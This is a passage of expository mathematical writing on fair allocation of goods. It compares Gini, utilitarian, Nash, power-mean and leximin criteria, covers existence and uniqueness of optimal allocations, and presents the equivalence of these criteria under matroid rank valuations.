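But Schneckenburger and colleagues prove that any deal can be necessary for some valuations, even one that involves every agent and every good. In one example, four agents hold one good each, with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If agents 1 and 2 swap goods, both get 10, and the same is true of agents 3 and 4. Either swap alone raises the index, from 0.115 to 0.346 for the first and to 0.128 for the second, because it leaves the other two agents far behind. Making both swaps at once lowers it to 0. So the rule blocks each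 swap unless both happen at once, even though each benefits two agents and harms nobody. The number of deals can also reach nᵐ − 1 for n agents and m goods, which is 728 for three agents and six goods.

The Gini index poses a further difficulty for deals, because the participants need to know more than the total. Suppose three agents move from (0, 5, 9) to (2, 2, 10). If two other agents have 5 each, the sum of pairwise differences rises from 36 to 38. If the other two have 1 each, it falls from 44 to 38. An additive criterion would rank the move the same way in both cases. According to Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh (2018), in a preprint of their paper, Schneckenburger and colleagues suspected that a convergence result for the Gini index would be very hard or impossible to obtain.

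Aleksandrov and colleagues propose a faster method that doesn't guarantee the lowest Gini index. It allocates the goods one at a time. Each good goes to an agent who wants it, chosen to keep the index as low as possible. Their preprint reports simulations with five agents and up to 100 randomly valued goods. With 100 goods, the method's Gini index was about half that of a similar method that minimises envy. But the envy method achieved about twice the total value, and its worst-off agent received about 80% more value. Aleksandrov and colleagues suggest that the Gini method tends to give goods to agents who value them little. When agents are equally well off, giving a good to someone who values it highly creates a larger gap than giving it to someone who barely wants it.

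## Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare as members or limits of the family

An inequality index measures how far apart the agents' values are, while a welfare function measures how well the group is doing. Rules maximise welfare, so we compare its negative with the convex criteria. With this change of sign, Nash welfare belongs to the family as long as every agent's value is positive. Utilitarian and egalitarian welfare are not strictly convex, but both are limits of strictly convex criteria.

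### The sum

Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, calls utilitarian welfare a pure efficiency criterion, since it ranks utilities of 101 and 0 above 50 and 50. Minus the sum of utilities is symmetric and convex, but it is linear and therefore not strictly convex, so equalising transfers leave it unchanged. It is constant across utilitarian-optimal allocations, so it cannot choose among them any more than the function that is 0 everywhere can. That function is also symmetric and convex, and *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part I* (2018) points out that every vector minimises it.

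Adding a small strictly convex term brings the sum into the family. Suppose we minimise

−Σ zᵢ + c Σ zᵢ²

for some c > 0. With finitely many candidate vectors and a small enough c, the largest total always wins, and the squares only break ties. In the example with the house and the football, (0, 22, 20) has a total of 42 and a sum of squares of 884, while (6, 15, 20) has 41 and 661. The first vector scores lower when c is below 1/223. So choosing the most equal of the utilitarian-optimal allocations can be the same as minimising one strictly convex function over all allocations. As c shrinks to 0 the function approaches minus the sum, and only at 0 itself does the tie-break disappear.

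### The product and the small constant

The strictly convex form of Nash welfare, −Σ ln zᵢ, is infinite when any value is 0, so Kawase and colleagues use −Σ ln(zᵢ + ε) instead, with a small positive ε.

The constant has to be small because maximum Nash welfare first maximizes the number of agents with a positive value and only then the product of those values, so it ranks (8, 1, 1) above (5, 5, 0). With the constant ε added to each value, the products are (8 + ε)(1 + ε)² and (5 + ε)²ε, and the first exceeds the second by 8 − 8ε. The repaired criterion therefore ranks the two vectors as Nash welfare does if ε is below 1, ties them at 1 and reverses them above 1.

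For n agents and m goods, each worth 0 or 1 to each agent, Kawase and colleagues prove that any ε below 1/(2m·n!)ⁿ⁺¹ is small enough. With three agents and six goods, this bound is about one in 27 million. They show that, even when some goods are divisible, every value in an optimal allocation is a fraction with a denominator of at most n. A positive value is therefore at least 1/n, and raising one more agent above 0 outweighs anything the others could lose. If two vectors have equally many zeros, multiplying their values by n! turns them into whole numbers. Unequal products of the positive values then differ by at least 1, and ε changes the difference by less than 1, so it can't reverse the ranking.

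The repaired criterion can still break a tie in Nash welfare. The vectors (2, 2, 10) and (1, 5, 8) both have a total of 14 and a product of 40. Adding ε = 0.01 to each entry changes the products to 40.44 and 40.53, so the repaired criterion prefers (1, 5, 8). Its optima are all maximum Nash welfare allocations, but it may exclude some maximum Nash welfare allocations.

With finely graded values, no single constant works for every problem, and neither does any other strictly convex function that is finite on all real vectors. Maximum Nash welfare ranks (6 − 2t, t, t) above (3, 3, 0) for every positive t below 3, because only the first gives all three agents something. If such a function always gave (6 − 2t, t, t) the lower score, then (6, 0, 0) would score no higher than (3, 3, 0), because convex functions that are finite everywhere are continuous and t can be arbitrarily close to 0. But an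 equalising transfer turns (6, 0, 0) into (3, 3, 0), so a symmetric strictly convex function must score (6, 0, 0) higher.

Negative values are a more basic obstacle. Cousins, Viswanathan and Zick (2023), in *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular*, study divisions that include chores, which lower the value of a bundle. Comparing products would then rank an allocation that gives two agents −2 each (a product of 4) above one that gives them 1 each (a product of 1). Cousins and colleagues therefore use leximin, which depends only on the order of the values.

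### Power means

One formula connects the sum, the product and the smallest value. For positive values and p ≠ 0, the power mean of order p is

Mₚ(z) = [(1/n) Σ zᵢᵖ]^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks vectors like the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest value. For p below 1, it is also the equally distributed equivalent behind the Atkinson index. The power means of three allocations from the house example, with M taken as 0 when p ≤ 0 and some value is 0, are as follows:

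| p | (0, 22, 20) | (6, 15, 20) | (9, 10, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13.67 | 13 |
| 1/2 | 9.33 | 12.95 | 12.57 |
| 0 | 0 | 12.16 | 12.16 |
| −1 | 0 | 10.59 | 11.49 |
| −∞ | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Of these three, the allocation that leaves agent 1 with nothing is best only when p is above about 0.93. (6, 15, 20) is best when p is between 0 and about 0.93, and the leximin allocation is best when p is below 0.

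Maximising Mₚ is the same as maximising Σ zᵢᵖ/p. The function zᵖ/p has first derivative zᵖ⁻¹, which is positive, and second derivative (p − 1)zᵖ⁻², which is negative when p < 1. So for these p the sum is strictly increasing and strictly concave on positive values. Dividing by p keeps the function increasing when p is negative, since zᵖ then falls as z rises. At p = 0, ln z replaces zᵖ/p, and its derivatives, 1/z and −1/z², are given by the same formulas.

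The mean itself isn't strictly concave, because scaling every value by a positive factor scales the mean by the same factor, which makes it linear along any ray from the origin. For example, (2, 8) and (4, 16) have geometric means of 4 and 8, and their midpoint, (3, 12), has a geometric mean of 6. This doesn't affect the choice of allocation, because the mean and the sum rank vectors identically. Two different vectors on the same ray also have different totals, and among positive vectors with the same total, the mean is strictly concave for every finite p below 1.

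For p above 1, zᵖ is strictly convex, so minimising the power mean with a fixed total favours more equal distributions. Minimising the sum of squares is the case p = 2, and as p grows the mean approaches the largest value. The power mean ignores how the total is distributed only when p = 1. When p is close to 1, zᵖ is approximately z + (p − 1)z ln z. With the total fixed, maximising the power mean for p just below 1 and minimising it for p just above 1 therefore both approximately minimise Σ zᵢ ln zᵢ, the criterion behind the Theil index.

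### The smallest value and leximin

Minus the smallest value is symmetric and convex but not strictly convex, because transfers between agents other than the worst-off one can leave it unchanged. For example, (4, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1) tie.

Adding a small enough multiple of the sum of squares would also break this tie, and with finitely many candidates it would still give priority to the smallest value. The result need not be leximin, though, so giving priority to the worst-off agent doesn't determine which criterion to use. For example, (1, 1, 6, 10) and (1, 3, 3, 11) both have a total of 18 and a smallest value of 1. Their sums of squares are 138 and 140, so the tie-break selects the first vector, which has the lower sum. Leximin selects the second, because its second-smallest value is 3 instead of 1.

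A convex criterion need not put the worst-off agent first. For example, minimizing the sum of squares ranks (0, 5, 9) above (2, 2, 10). A strictly convex criterion breaks the ties that egalitarian welfare leaves, but it may also reverse the egalitarian ranking where there is no tie.

A rule that minimises the largest value has the same weakness, since it ranks (3, 3, 0) and (3, 2, 1) equally. Leximax breaks the tie by comparing the second-largest values. Endriss also defines elitist welfare, which is the largest value, to be maximised. It is outside the family because taking value from a single best-off agent always lowers it.

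### Leximin and leximax as sums of steep exponentials

Leximin and leximax compare vectors, but a single sum can often give the same ranking. *Two Proofs of a Structural Theorem of Decreasing Minimization* (Murota and Tamura, 2025) uses the sum of 10ᶻ for four agents, which gives (2, 1, 1, 0) a score of 121 and (2, 2, 0, 0) a score of 202. The digits count the agents at each level, so 121 means that one agent has 2, two have 1 and one has 0. Comparing the scores therefore compares the number of agents at the highest level first, then at the next, as leximax does. The sum of 10⁻ᶻ starts from the lowest level instead. It gives the same vectors scores of 1.21 and 2.02, where the digit before the decimal point is the number of agents who have 0.

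Kawase and colleagues prove a version for values that need not be whole numbers. On any finite set of candidate vectors, a leximin vector minimises a sum of steep decreasing exponentials, and a leximax vector minimises a sum of steep increasing ones.

To prove the leximin case, sort every candidate from smallest to largest and let x be a leximin vector. If all candidates contain the same numbers, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let δ be the smallest positive amount by which an entry of x exceeds the entry in the same position of another candidate, and define

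Φ(z) = Σ b^(−zᵢ/δ), with b = 2n.

Take any candidate y that contains different numbers, and let k be the first position where it differs from x. Since x is leximin, yₖ is at most xₖ − δ. The terms before position k cancel. Let t = b^(−xₖ/δ), which is the kth term of x. Lowering a value by δ multiplies its term by b, so the kth term of y is at least bt. The remaining terms of x, including the kth, number at most n, and none is larger than t. Therefore

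Φ(y) − Φ(x) ≥ bt − nt = nt > 0.

For leximax, sort from largest to smallest and replace −zᵢ with zᵢ.

The base has to be large because one agent's shortfall in y must outweigh everything that up to n agents contribute in x. A base above n ensures this, so 2n is more than enough. For whole numbers, where δ can be 1, Murota and Tamura show that a base of exactly n is enough for two or more agents. If b is below n, the method can fail. A vector with 1 for everyone scores n/b, which is more than 1, while a vector with 0 for one agent and a very large value for all the others scores barely more than 1. Minimizing the sum therefore selects the second vector, although the first is better under leximin.

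Too small a base can also fail to select the leximin vector when totals are equal. With four agents and base 2, (1, 1, 1, 12) scores 1.50 and (0, 5, 5, 5) scores 1.09, so the second is selected because its score is lower. With base 4 the scores are 0.75 and 1.003, so the first, which is the leximin vector, is selected. It raises the smallest value from 0 to 1 but gives two agents 1 instead of 5.

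Zhu and colleagues use the number of goods as the base when each good adds 0 or 1 to the total. This works whenever there are at least two goods, even if there are more agents than goods, because the number of agents with a positive value can't exceed the number of goods.

For whole-number vectors, Frank and Murota prove the result for any set of candidates, finite or infinite, because different whole numbers are at least 1 apart. They add that the idea isn't particularly new and that similar ideas appear in older work on majorization.

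Divisible goods allow infinitely many value vectors, but Kawase and colleagues reduce the problem to a finite set when goods are worth 0 or 1. Once the indivisible goods are assigned, the divisible goods can produce a single best value vector, which is the same for leximin, leximax and every convex criterion. The indivisible goods can be assigned in only finitely many ways, so only finitely many vectors remain to compare. But the value of δ depends on these vectors, so a function that works for one problem may not be steep enough for another.

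### Why one function can't cover all real vectors

No real-valued function represents leximin on all real vectors, whether or not it is convex. With three agents, this is true even if the total is fixed. Suppose that f gave the better vector the higher number in every comparison. For each number a between 0 and 1, consider

(a, 2, 10 − a) and (a, 3, 9 − a).

Both have a total of 12, and leximin prefers the second, so f gives the second a higher value, and there is a rational number in the gap between the two values. If b is larger than a, leximin ranks both vectors that start with b above both that start with a, so the gap for b lies entirely above the gap for a. Each real number between 0 and 1 would therefore have a different rational number in its gap. But there are only countably many rational numbers and uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1, so f can't exist.

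The same argument works for leximax with the signs reversed. With two agents and a fixed total, egalitarian welfare already represents leximin, because the smaller value determines the larger one.

A series of ever steeper functions can still approach leximin. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) prove in *Lexicographic Optimization* that the minimisers of Σ exp(−czᵢ) approach the leximin vector as c grows if the feasible vectors form a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces. They do when the goods are divisible and valuations are additive. The two smallest values never fall short of their leximin levels by more than about (ln n)/c, but the larger ones can approach theirs arbitrarily slowly.

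On other infinite sets, the minimisers may never get close to the leximin vector. Abernethy and colleagues construct an example for eight or more agents from two joined line segments. With eight agents, and 1 added to every value to avoid negative numbers, the leximin vector gives seven agents 1 and the eighth 2. The set also contains vectors in which one agent has 1 − t/2, six have 1 + t/4 and the eighth has 1.5, for small positive t. For every c of at least 2, the exponential sum ranks a vector of this type above the leximin vector, because the six agents' small gains outweigh the one agent's small loss, and the eighth agent's loss of half a unit hardly counts. As c grows, t shrinks towards 0, but the eighth agent stays at 1.5.

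### The notions side by side

Each function in the table is one to minimise, and b is a large enough base for the candidates in question.

| Notion | Function | Strictly convex? | Indifferent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare | −Σ zᵢ | No | Any change that keeps the total |
| Nash welfare, all values positive | −Σ ln zᵢ | Yes | Changes that keep the product |
| Nash welfare with the constant | −Σ ln(zᵢ + ε) | Yes, for zᵢ > −ε | Changes that keep the product of the zᵢ + ε |
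| Power mean, p < 1 and p ≠ 0 | −Σ zᵢᵖ/p | Yes, on positive values | Changes that keep Σ zᵢᵖ |
| Egalitarian welfare | −min zᵢ | No | Any change that keeps the smallest value |
| Largest value | max zᵢ | No | Any change that keeps the largest value |
| Leximin, finite set | Σ b^(−zᵢ) | Yes | Only rearrangements |
| Leximax, finite set | Σ b^(zᵢ) | Yes | Only rearrangements |

Envy-freeness has no row because it isn't a function of the value vector. Suppose A wants goods 1, 2 and 3, while B and C each want goods 2, 3, 4 and 5. A gets good 1. If B gets goods 2 and 3 and C gets goods 4 and 5, the value vector is (1, 2, 2), and A envies B, who has two goods that A wants. If B instead gets goods 2 and 4 and C gets goods 3 and 5, the value vector is still (1, 2, 2), but nobody envies anyone.

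Proportionality requires each agent to get at least 1/n of what all the goods together are worth to that agent. The value vector doesn't include these totals. Here A needs a value of at least 1, while B and C need at least 4/3. Even with these thresholds known, a symmetric function can't test for proportionality. Giving A goods 1 and 2, B good 3 and C the rest produces (2, 1, 2), which leaves B short. The function has the same value at (1, 2, 2), which meets all three thresholds.

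## Existence and uniqueness of an optimum for a single criterion

An allocation is optimal for a convex criterion Φ if no other allocation has a lower score. In ordinary division problems, an optimum always exists. Whether it is unique depends mainly on whether the set of feasible value vectors is convex, meaning that every mixture of two feasible vectors is also feasible.

### When an optimum exists

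Indivisible goods can be allocated in only finitely many ways, so at least one allocation has the lowest score. With three agents and six goods, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 allocations, since each good can go to any agent or to nobody.

With divisible goods there are infinitely many allocations, and there may be none with the lowest score. For example, suppose two agents share one divisible good and the first must get strictly more than the second. The sum of squares approaches 1/2 as the split approaches equality, but no permitted split reaches it. A minimum does exist if the set of value vectors is closed (it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members) and bounded. This is because a convex function that is finite on all real vectors is continuous, and a continuous function always has a minimum on a closed and bounded set.

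Without strict inequalities of this kind, divisible goods give a closed and bounded set of value vectors, because the fractions πᵢₑ lie between 0 and 1, the fractions of each good add up to at most 1, and the values depend continuously on the fractions. The total value is also continuous, so the utilitarian-optimal vectors form a closed set too. If some goods are indivisible, each way of assigning them gives a closed and bounded set, and the best score overall is the lowest of finitely many minima.

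Minus the sum of logarithms is infinite when any agent's value is zero, so the existence of a minimum needs a separate argument. Suppose some allocation gives everyone a positive value, and let P be the product of those values. If no agent's value can exceed M, any allocation with a product of at least P gives each agent at least P/Mⁿ⁻¹. We can ignore allocations with a smaller product because they have a larger criterion value. The logarithms are finite and continuous on the remaining allocations, so a minimum exists.

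There may be no such allocation among the candidates, even when the goods are divisible. In the example with the house and the football, agent 1 gets nothing in any utilitarian-optimal allocation, so every candidate has an infinite score.

### Why a convex set has only one best vector

Suppose two different feasible vectors x and y both have the lowest score, m. If the feasible set is convex, it also contains their midpoint, and strict convexity gives

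Φ((x + y)/2) < ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(y) = m.

But no feasible vector can score below m, so x and y can't both be optimal. The argument doesn't use symmetry, so a criterion that gives some agents extra weight also has a single best vector.

Divisible goods with additive values give a convex set because we can mix the allocations themselves. If π and π′ are two allocations, giving agent i the fraction λπᵢₑ + (1 − λ)π′ᵢₑ of each good hands out no more than is available. The agent's value is then

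Σₑ vᵢₑ(λπᵢₑ + (1 − λ)π′ᵢₑ) = λzᵢ + (1 − λ)z′ᵢ.

For example, suppose all the items were divisible. Splitting the teddy bear and the football equally between agents 1 and 2 would then give (4.5, 16, 20), which is halfway between (0, 22, 20) and (9, 10, 20). Mixing two utilitarian-optimal allocations gives another one, because its total utility is a weighted average of their equal totals, so the set of choices remains convex when restricted to these allocations.

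Without additive valuations, the optimum may not be unique. Suppose two agents share a divisible good, and a fraction t of it is worth t² to either of them, perhaps because small amounts are of little use. The highest total utility is 1, achieved only by giving the whole good to one agent, so the utilitarian-optimal vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every symmetric convex criterion scores these two equally. Their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), is not attainable, and an even split gives only (1/4, 1/4).

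On a convex set, maximum Nash welfare also selects a single utility vector. If two vectors gave positive utility to different groups of agents, each as large as possible, their midpoint would give positive utility to more agents. The group is therefore fixed, and the sum of its members' log utilities is strictly concave. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, note that leximin has a unique maximum on every closed, bounded and convex set. Two different leximin maxima would contain the same numbers in a different order, and their midpoint would be more equal and rank higher.

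Bogomolnaia and colleagues also show how uniqueness can fail when the rule doesn't minimise a convex function. They study a rule that gives agents equal budgets and finds prices at which their purchases exactly use up the items. For goods, the resulting allocations are those that maximise the product of the agents' values, so they all have the same value vector. For chores, they correspond to the efficient points where the product of the agents' disutilities is stationary, and there can be exponentially many of these.

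### Cutting a heterogeneous good

Averaging two ways of cutting a cake with cherries on one side is less straightforward, because the value of a fraction of the cake depends on which part it is, and each crumb has to go to one agent. The set of value vectors is still convex if each agent's values for separate parts add up and no single point has value by itself.

The proof relies on Lyapunov's theorem that a vector-valued measure without atoms has a closed and convex range (Tardella 1990, *A New Proof of the Lyapunov Convexity Theorem*). An atom is a part with positive value that can't be divided into two parts of positive value. For a cake, the measure of a part is the vector of all agents' values for it.

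To average two divisions, we cut the cake along the lines of both. Each region goes to some agent j in the first division and some agent k in the second. The range of values for parts of the region includes the values of the empty part and of the whole region, so it also includes the point halfway between them. Some part of the region is therefore worth exactly half as much as the whole to every agent. We give that part to j and the rest to k. After we do this in every region, each agent's value is the average of their values in the two divisions.

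For example, let the cake be the interval from 0 to 1. Agent A values all of it evenly, while agent B values the part from 0 to x at x². The middle half, from 1/4 to 3/4, is worth 1/2 to A and 9/16 − 1/16 = 1/2 to B. Giving it to A and the rest to B yields the values (1/2, 1/2), the midpoint between (1, 0), where A gets everything, and (0, 1), where B does. This division isn't efficient, since giving A the left half and B the right half yields (1/2, 3/4).

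Existence is also harder to prove for a cake. Suppose we cut the cake into equal strips and give them to A and B alternately. As the strips get thinner, the values approach (1/2, 1/2), but the pieces don't converge to any particular piece. If no division had these limiting values, an optimum might not exist. Here, giving one person the middle half and the other person the rest achieves them.

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Relations among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*, proved that the set of values agents can get from clean cuts is always closed and bounded. If there are no atoms, the set is also convex. To show this, they first allowed agents to share every point of the cake in any proportions, which gives a closed, bounded and convex set, and then used Lyapunov's theorem to show that clean cuts can produce the same values. With atoms, the set produced by clean cuts need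 not be convex. Dubins and Spanier applied these ideas to cake-cutting in 1961.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, use this result to study rules that apply an increasing function w to each agent's value and maximise the sum. If w is continuous, an optimal division exists. If w is also strictly concave, each agent gets the same value in every optimal division. Conversely, they prove that if w is smooth but not strictly concave, some cake has several optimal value vectors. Suppose only Alice wants one slice and only Bob wants another, each worth 1 to the person who wants it, and both value a third slice at 2. If w is a straight line between 1 and 3, every way of dividing the third slice is optimal, whereas if w is strictly concave, the only optimal value vector is (2, 2).

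### One score, one vector or one allocation

A claim that the optimum is unique could refer to the score, the value vector or the allocation. The lowest score is unique if it exists, since it is a single number. The midpoint argument shows that the value vector is also unique, but it does not show that the allocation is.

Suppose the example with six goods had a second B/C good, and all seven goods were divisible. The best vector is (3, 2, 2) under every convex criterion. A takes the three uncontested goods, B takes the A/B good and C takes the A/C good. B can take any fraction t of one B/C good and 1 − t of the other, leaving the rest to C, so infinitely many allocations are optimal. With only one B/C good, only one allocation gives the best vector, and it splits that good equally between B and C.

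The group's choice among optimal allocations can matter in practice because some split more goods than others. If t is 1/2, both B/C goods are split, while if t is 1, neither is. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that, for n agents and p goods, every efficient value vector has an allocation in which at least (n − 1)(p − 1) of the np fractions are 0. At most n + p − 1 fractions are then positive, and each good has at least one positive fraction, so at most n − 1 goods are split. Three agents, for example, never need to split more than two goods, however many goods there are. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also show that, except for special combinations of values, each efficient vector comes from only one allocation. Values of 0 or 1 often form such combinations, because several agents value the same goods identically.

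The optimal vector also doesn't determine how agents value each other's shares. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's objective depends only on the values agents place on their own pieces, so with three or more agents, the values they place on other agents' pieces can vary between optimal divisions. Their uniqueness proof wrongly treats the objective as strictly concave in all of these values together, but its conclusion still holds because it concerns only the values agents place on their own pieces.

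In some problems the values do determine the allocation. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026) considers agents who each have an ideal share of a resource. The proposed rule starts from equal shares and chooses the leximin vector of gains, where an agent's gain is how far their share moves towards their ideal. Each agent's gain and the direction of their ideal determine their final share, so a unique vector of gains implies a unique allocation.

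Otherwise, a criterion must depend on more than the values to guarantee a unique allocation. *Existence and Optimality of Envy-Free random allocations* (2026) adds a strictly concave function of the random allocation itself to a weighted sum of values, so there is only one maximiser. For divisible goods, we could similarly choose the optimal allocation with the smallest sum of squared fractions. With two B/C goods, this selects t = 1/2, which splits both goods although neither needs to be split.

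Finding an allocation that produces the vector can also be difficult. When goods are worth 0 or 1 and are all divisible or all indivisible, Kawase and colleagues compute one as a network flow. One unit flows from each good to the agents who want it, and the total flow to agent i is capped at zᵢ. A flow that uses up all the goods gives the fraction of each good that each agent receives. When some goods are divisible and others are indivisible, even checking whether any allocation produces a given vector is NP-hard.

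### Ties without convexity

If the feasible set isn't convex, the midpoint of two optimal vectors may not be feasible, so more than one vector can be optimal. In Kawase and colleagues' example with one divisible and one indivisible good, (1, 1/2, 1/2) and its two rearrangements are all optimal. The average of the three, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), would be better, but it isn't feasible because whoever gets the indivisible good has at least 1.

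These three vectors contain the same numbers and differ only in who gets which. When goods are indivisible and worth 0 or 1, all optimal vectors are rearrangements of each other. In general, though, tied vectors can contain different numbers. Suppose three heirs have to choose between two complete settlements, worth (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 4) to them. Both total 6 and have a sum of squares of 18.

| Criterion | (0, 3, 3) | (1, 1, 4) | Selected |
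|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 18 | 18 | Both |
| Sum of cubes | 54 | 66 | (0, 3, 3) |
| Sum of z ln z | 6.59 | 5.55 | (1, 1, 4) |

The average value is 2, and the differences from it are (−2, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 2). Apart from their order, these differ only in sign, so their sums of squares are equal. The sum of cubes penalises a value far above the average more heavily, while the sum of z ln z penalises one far below it more heavily. So heirs who agree to minimise the sum of squares still have to choose between the two allocations on some other basis.

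Frank and Murota's vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, 1) are another such tie, since both have a total of 2 and a sum of squares of 4. Such a tie can't occur with two agents and a fixed total, because the score rises with the gap between their values, and the total and the gap determine both values up to a swap.

With three or more agents, two vectors can have equal totals without either majorizing the other. Some symmetric strictly convex criterion then gives them equal scores. This is because one such criterion ranks the first vector above the second, and another ranks the second above the first. Any weighted average of these two criteria is also symmetric and strictly convex, and as the weight shifts gradually from one to the other, the vectors' scores are equal at some point.

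### Lotteries and expected values

Lotteries over indivisible allocations make the set of expected values convex, since we can mix two lotteries by using a coin toss to decide which to hold. Suppose the heirs choose the settlement worth (1, 1, 4) with probability p and the other one otherwise. Their expected values are (p, 3 − 2p, 3 + p), and the sum of squares is

18 − 6p + 6p².

The score is lowest at p = 1/2, where the expected values are (0.5, 2, 3.5) and the score is 16.5. Other criteria also have a single best lottery, but at a different p, about 0.32 for the sum of cubes and about 0.70 for the sum of z ln z.

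*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) points out that no lottery over allocations has a higher expected total than the best single allocation, because a lottery's expected total is an average of the totals it might produce. A lottery therefore reaches the maximum only if every allocation it might select is utilitarian-optimal.

However, lotteries can make an optimum easier to find. With additive values, finding a single allocation that maximises the smallest value is NP-hard, but Hartman and colleagues give a fast method for finding a lottery whose expected values are leximin-optimal. The method requires only a way to maximise weighted sums of values, which is easy because each good can go to the agent with the highest weighted value for it.

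However, the uniqueness result applies only to expected values. Whatever the heirs' lottery selects, the settlement they receive has a sum of squares of 18. Different lotteries can also have the same expected values. If two agents want the same two goods, giving each agent one good yields (1, 1). Giving both goods to the winner of a coin toss yields the same expected values but leaves the loser with nothing. A criterion applied to expected values scores these two procedures equally.

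If values aren't additive, each good's chance of going to each agent doesn't determine the expected values. *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (Imamura and Kawase, 2026) gives the example of a school with two places that values diversity. Students a and b are of the same type and c is of another. One lottery admits a and c with probability 1/2 and otherwise only b. Another admits a and b with probability 1/2 and otherwise only c. Each student has a 1/2 chance of admission in both lotteries, but the school prefers the first because its class of two is more diverse. We therefore have to mix whole allocations, not just each good's probabilities, to preserve convexity.

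When values are additive, a result in Allaart's *Bounds on the Non-convexity of Ranges of Vector Measures with Atoms* limits how far the best-matching allocation can be from the agents' expected values under a lottery. The bound depends on the most valuable atom, which for indivisible goods is the most valuable single good. If no good is worth more than α to anyone, then for any lottery that always hands out all the goods, some allocation gives each of the n agents a value within (n − 1)α/n of what they expected. For three agents and goods worth at most 1, the difference is at most 2/3. It is exactly 2/3 if they hold an equal lottery for a single good worth 1 to each of them, since the winner expects 1/3 and gets 1. The allocation closest to the expected values need not be optimal for Φ, or even have the highest total.

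## Goods that add zero or one: why all criteria select the same allocations

The heirs choosing between settlements worth (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 4) have to agree on a criterion, because different convex criteria select different settlements. But suppose each extra good adds 0 or 1 to an agent's value, and never adds more to a bundle than it would to part of that bundle. Under these matroid rank valuations, every convex criterion selects the same allocations, and so do leximin and maximum Nash welfare.

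### Matroid rank valuations

Suppose a student signs up for Logic, Music, Physics and Latin. Logic and Music both meet on Monday at ten, Physics meets on Tuesday, and Latin meets on Wednesday. No student may take more than two courses. The value of a bundle of seats is the largest number of these courses that the student can take with it. Music adds 1 to an empty bundle but nothing to a bundle that contains Logic. Latin adds 1 to Logic alone but nothing to Logic and Physics together.

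A bundle is clean if removing any good would lower its value, which for these valuations means that its value equals the number of goods in it. Logic and Physics form a clean bundle, while Logic and Music don't. Clean bundles have two properties that make them a matroid:

1. Removing goods from a clean bundle leaves a clean bundle.
2. If one clean bundle has fewer goods than another, some good from the larger one can join the smaller one and keep it clean.

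For example, we can't add Logic to a bundle that contains only Music, but we can add Physics. The value of a bundle, which mathematicians call its rank, is the size of the largest clean bundle inside it.

Benabbou and colleagues use course allocation as their first example of a matroid, but whether the second property holds depends on the timetable. If Chemistry meets on both Monday and Tuesday at ten, it is a clean bundle of one course, and Logic and Physics are a clean bundle of two. Neither can be added to Chemistry, so the property fails. The model therefore fits courses that each take a single slot, but not always courses that take several.

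*Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2020) gives the example of art students who want as many shifts as possible as museum guides. The museum allows each student at most one shift a day and fewer than five a week. These limits preserve both properties. Both also hold without limits, as in the example with six goods, where agents count the goods they want.

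### The value vectors form an M-convex set

In the example with six goods, A must get at least the three goods that nobody else wants. A and B together must get at least four, because the A/B good has to go to one of them. In general, an efficient allocation gives any group at least the goods that only its members want:

| Group | Least total |
|---|---|
| A | 3 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 4 |
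| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 1 |
| All three | 6 |

Write p(X) for the bound on group X. These bounds are supermodular, which means that

p(X) + p(Y) ≤ p(X ∩ Y) + p(X ∪ Y)

for any two groups X and Y. If X is A and B, and Y is A and C, this says that 4 + 4 ≤ 3 + 6. The real vectors that add up to 6 and meet all the bounds form a base-polyhedron, and the whole-number vectors among them form an M-convex set.

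We can list that set. B and C have at least 1 together, so A has 3, 4 or 5. A and C have at least 4 together, so B has at most 2. By the same argument, C has at most 2. This leaves (5, 1, 0), (5, 0, 1), (4, 2, 0), (4, 0, 2), (4, 1, 1), (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2). These are exactly the value vectors of the efficient allocations.

According to Frank and Murota, Murota first defined M-convex sets by an exchange property. Suppose x and y are in the set and agent i has more in x than in y. Then some agent j has less in x than in y, and both vectors stay in the set when one unit moves from i to j in x and from j to i in y. For example, A has more in (5, 1, 0) than in (3, 1, 2), and C has less. Moving one unit from A to C in the first vector and from C to A in the second turns both into (4, 1, 1). The heirs' two settlements lack this property, since no one-unit move turns either into the other.

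Under matroid rank valuations, the value vectors of utilitarian-optimal allocations always form an M-convex set. So the least total value a group of agents can receive in such an allocation is the highest possible total for all agents minus the most that the other agents could get by themselves. For A, this minimum is 6 − 3 = 3, because B and C together want three of the goods.

### The equivalence theorem

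Benabbou and colleagues prove that, under matroid rank valuations, the following are the same allocations for every symmetric strictly convex function Φ:

- the allocations that minimise Φ among utilitarian-optimal ones
- the leximin allocations
- the maximum Nash welfare allocations

Leximin and maximum Nash welfare consider all allocations, not just utilitarian-optimal ones. The theorem therefore also implies that neither rule sacrifices any total value.

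**Pareto optimality implies the highest total.** We can describe an allocation with clean bundles as a set of agent–good pairs, and its total value is the number of pairs. No good may appear in two pairs, and the goods paired with each agent must form a clean bundle. Each restriction defines a matroid on the pairs. Jack Edmonds proved that if a set meets both restrictions but isn't as large as possible, an augmenting path can enlarge it by one pair.

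For example, suppose one student has Logic, another wants only Logic, and nobody has taken Music. Music clashes with Logic, so the first student can't take both, but can switch to Music and leave Logic for the second student. The total rises from 1 to 2 and nobody is worse off. Every augmenting path raises the total without making anyone worse off, so an allocation below the highest total isn't Pareto optimal. Leximin and maximum Nash welfare allocations are always Pareto optimal, so they have the highest total.

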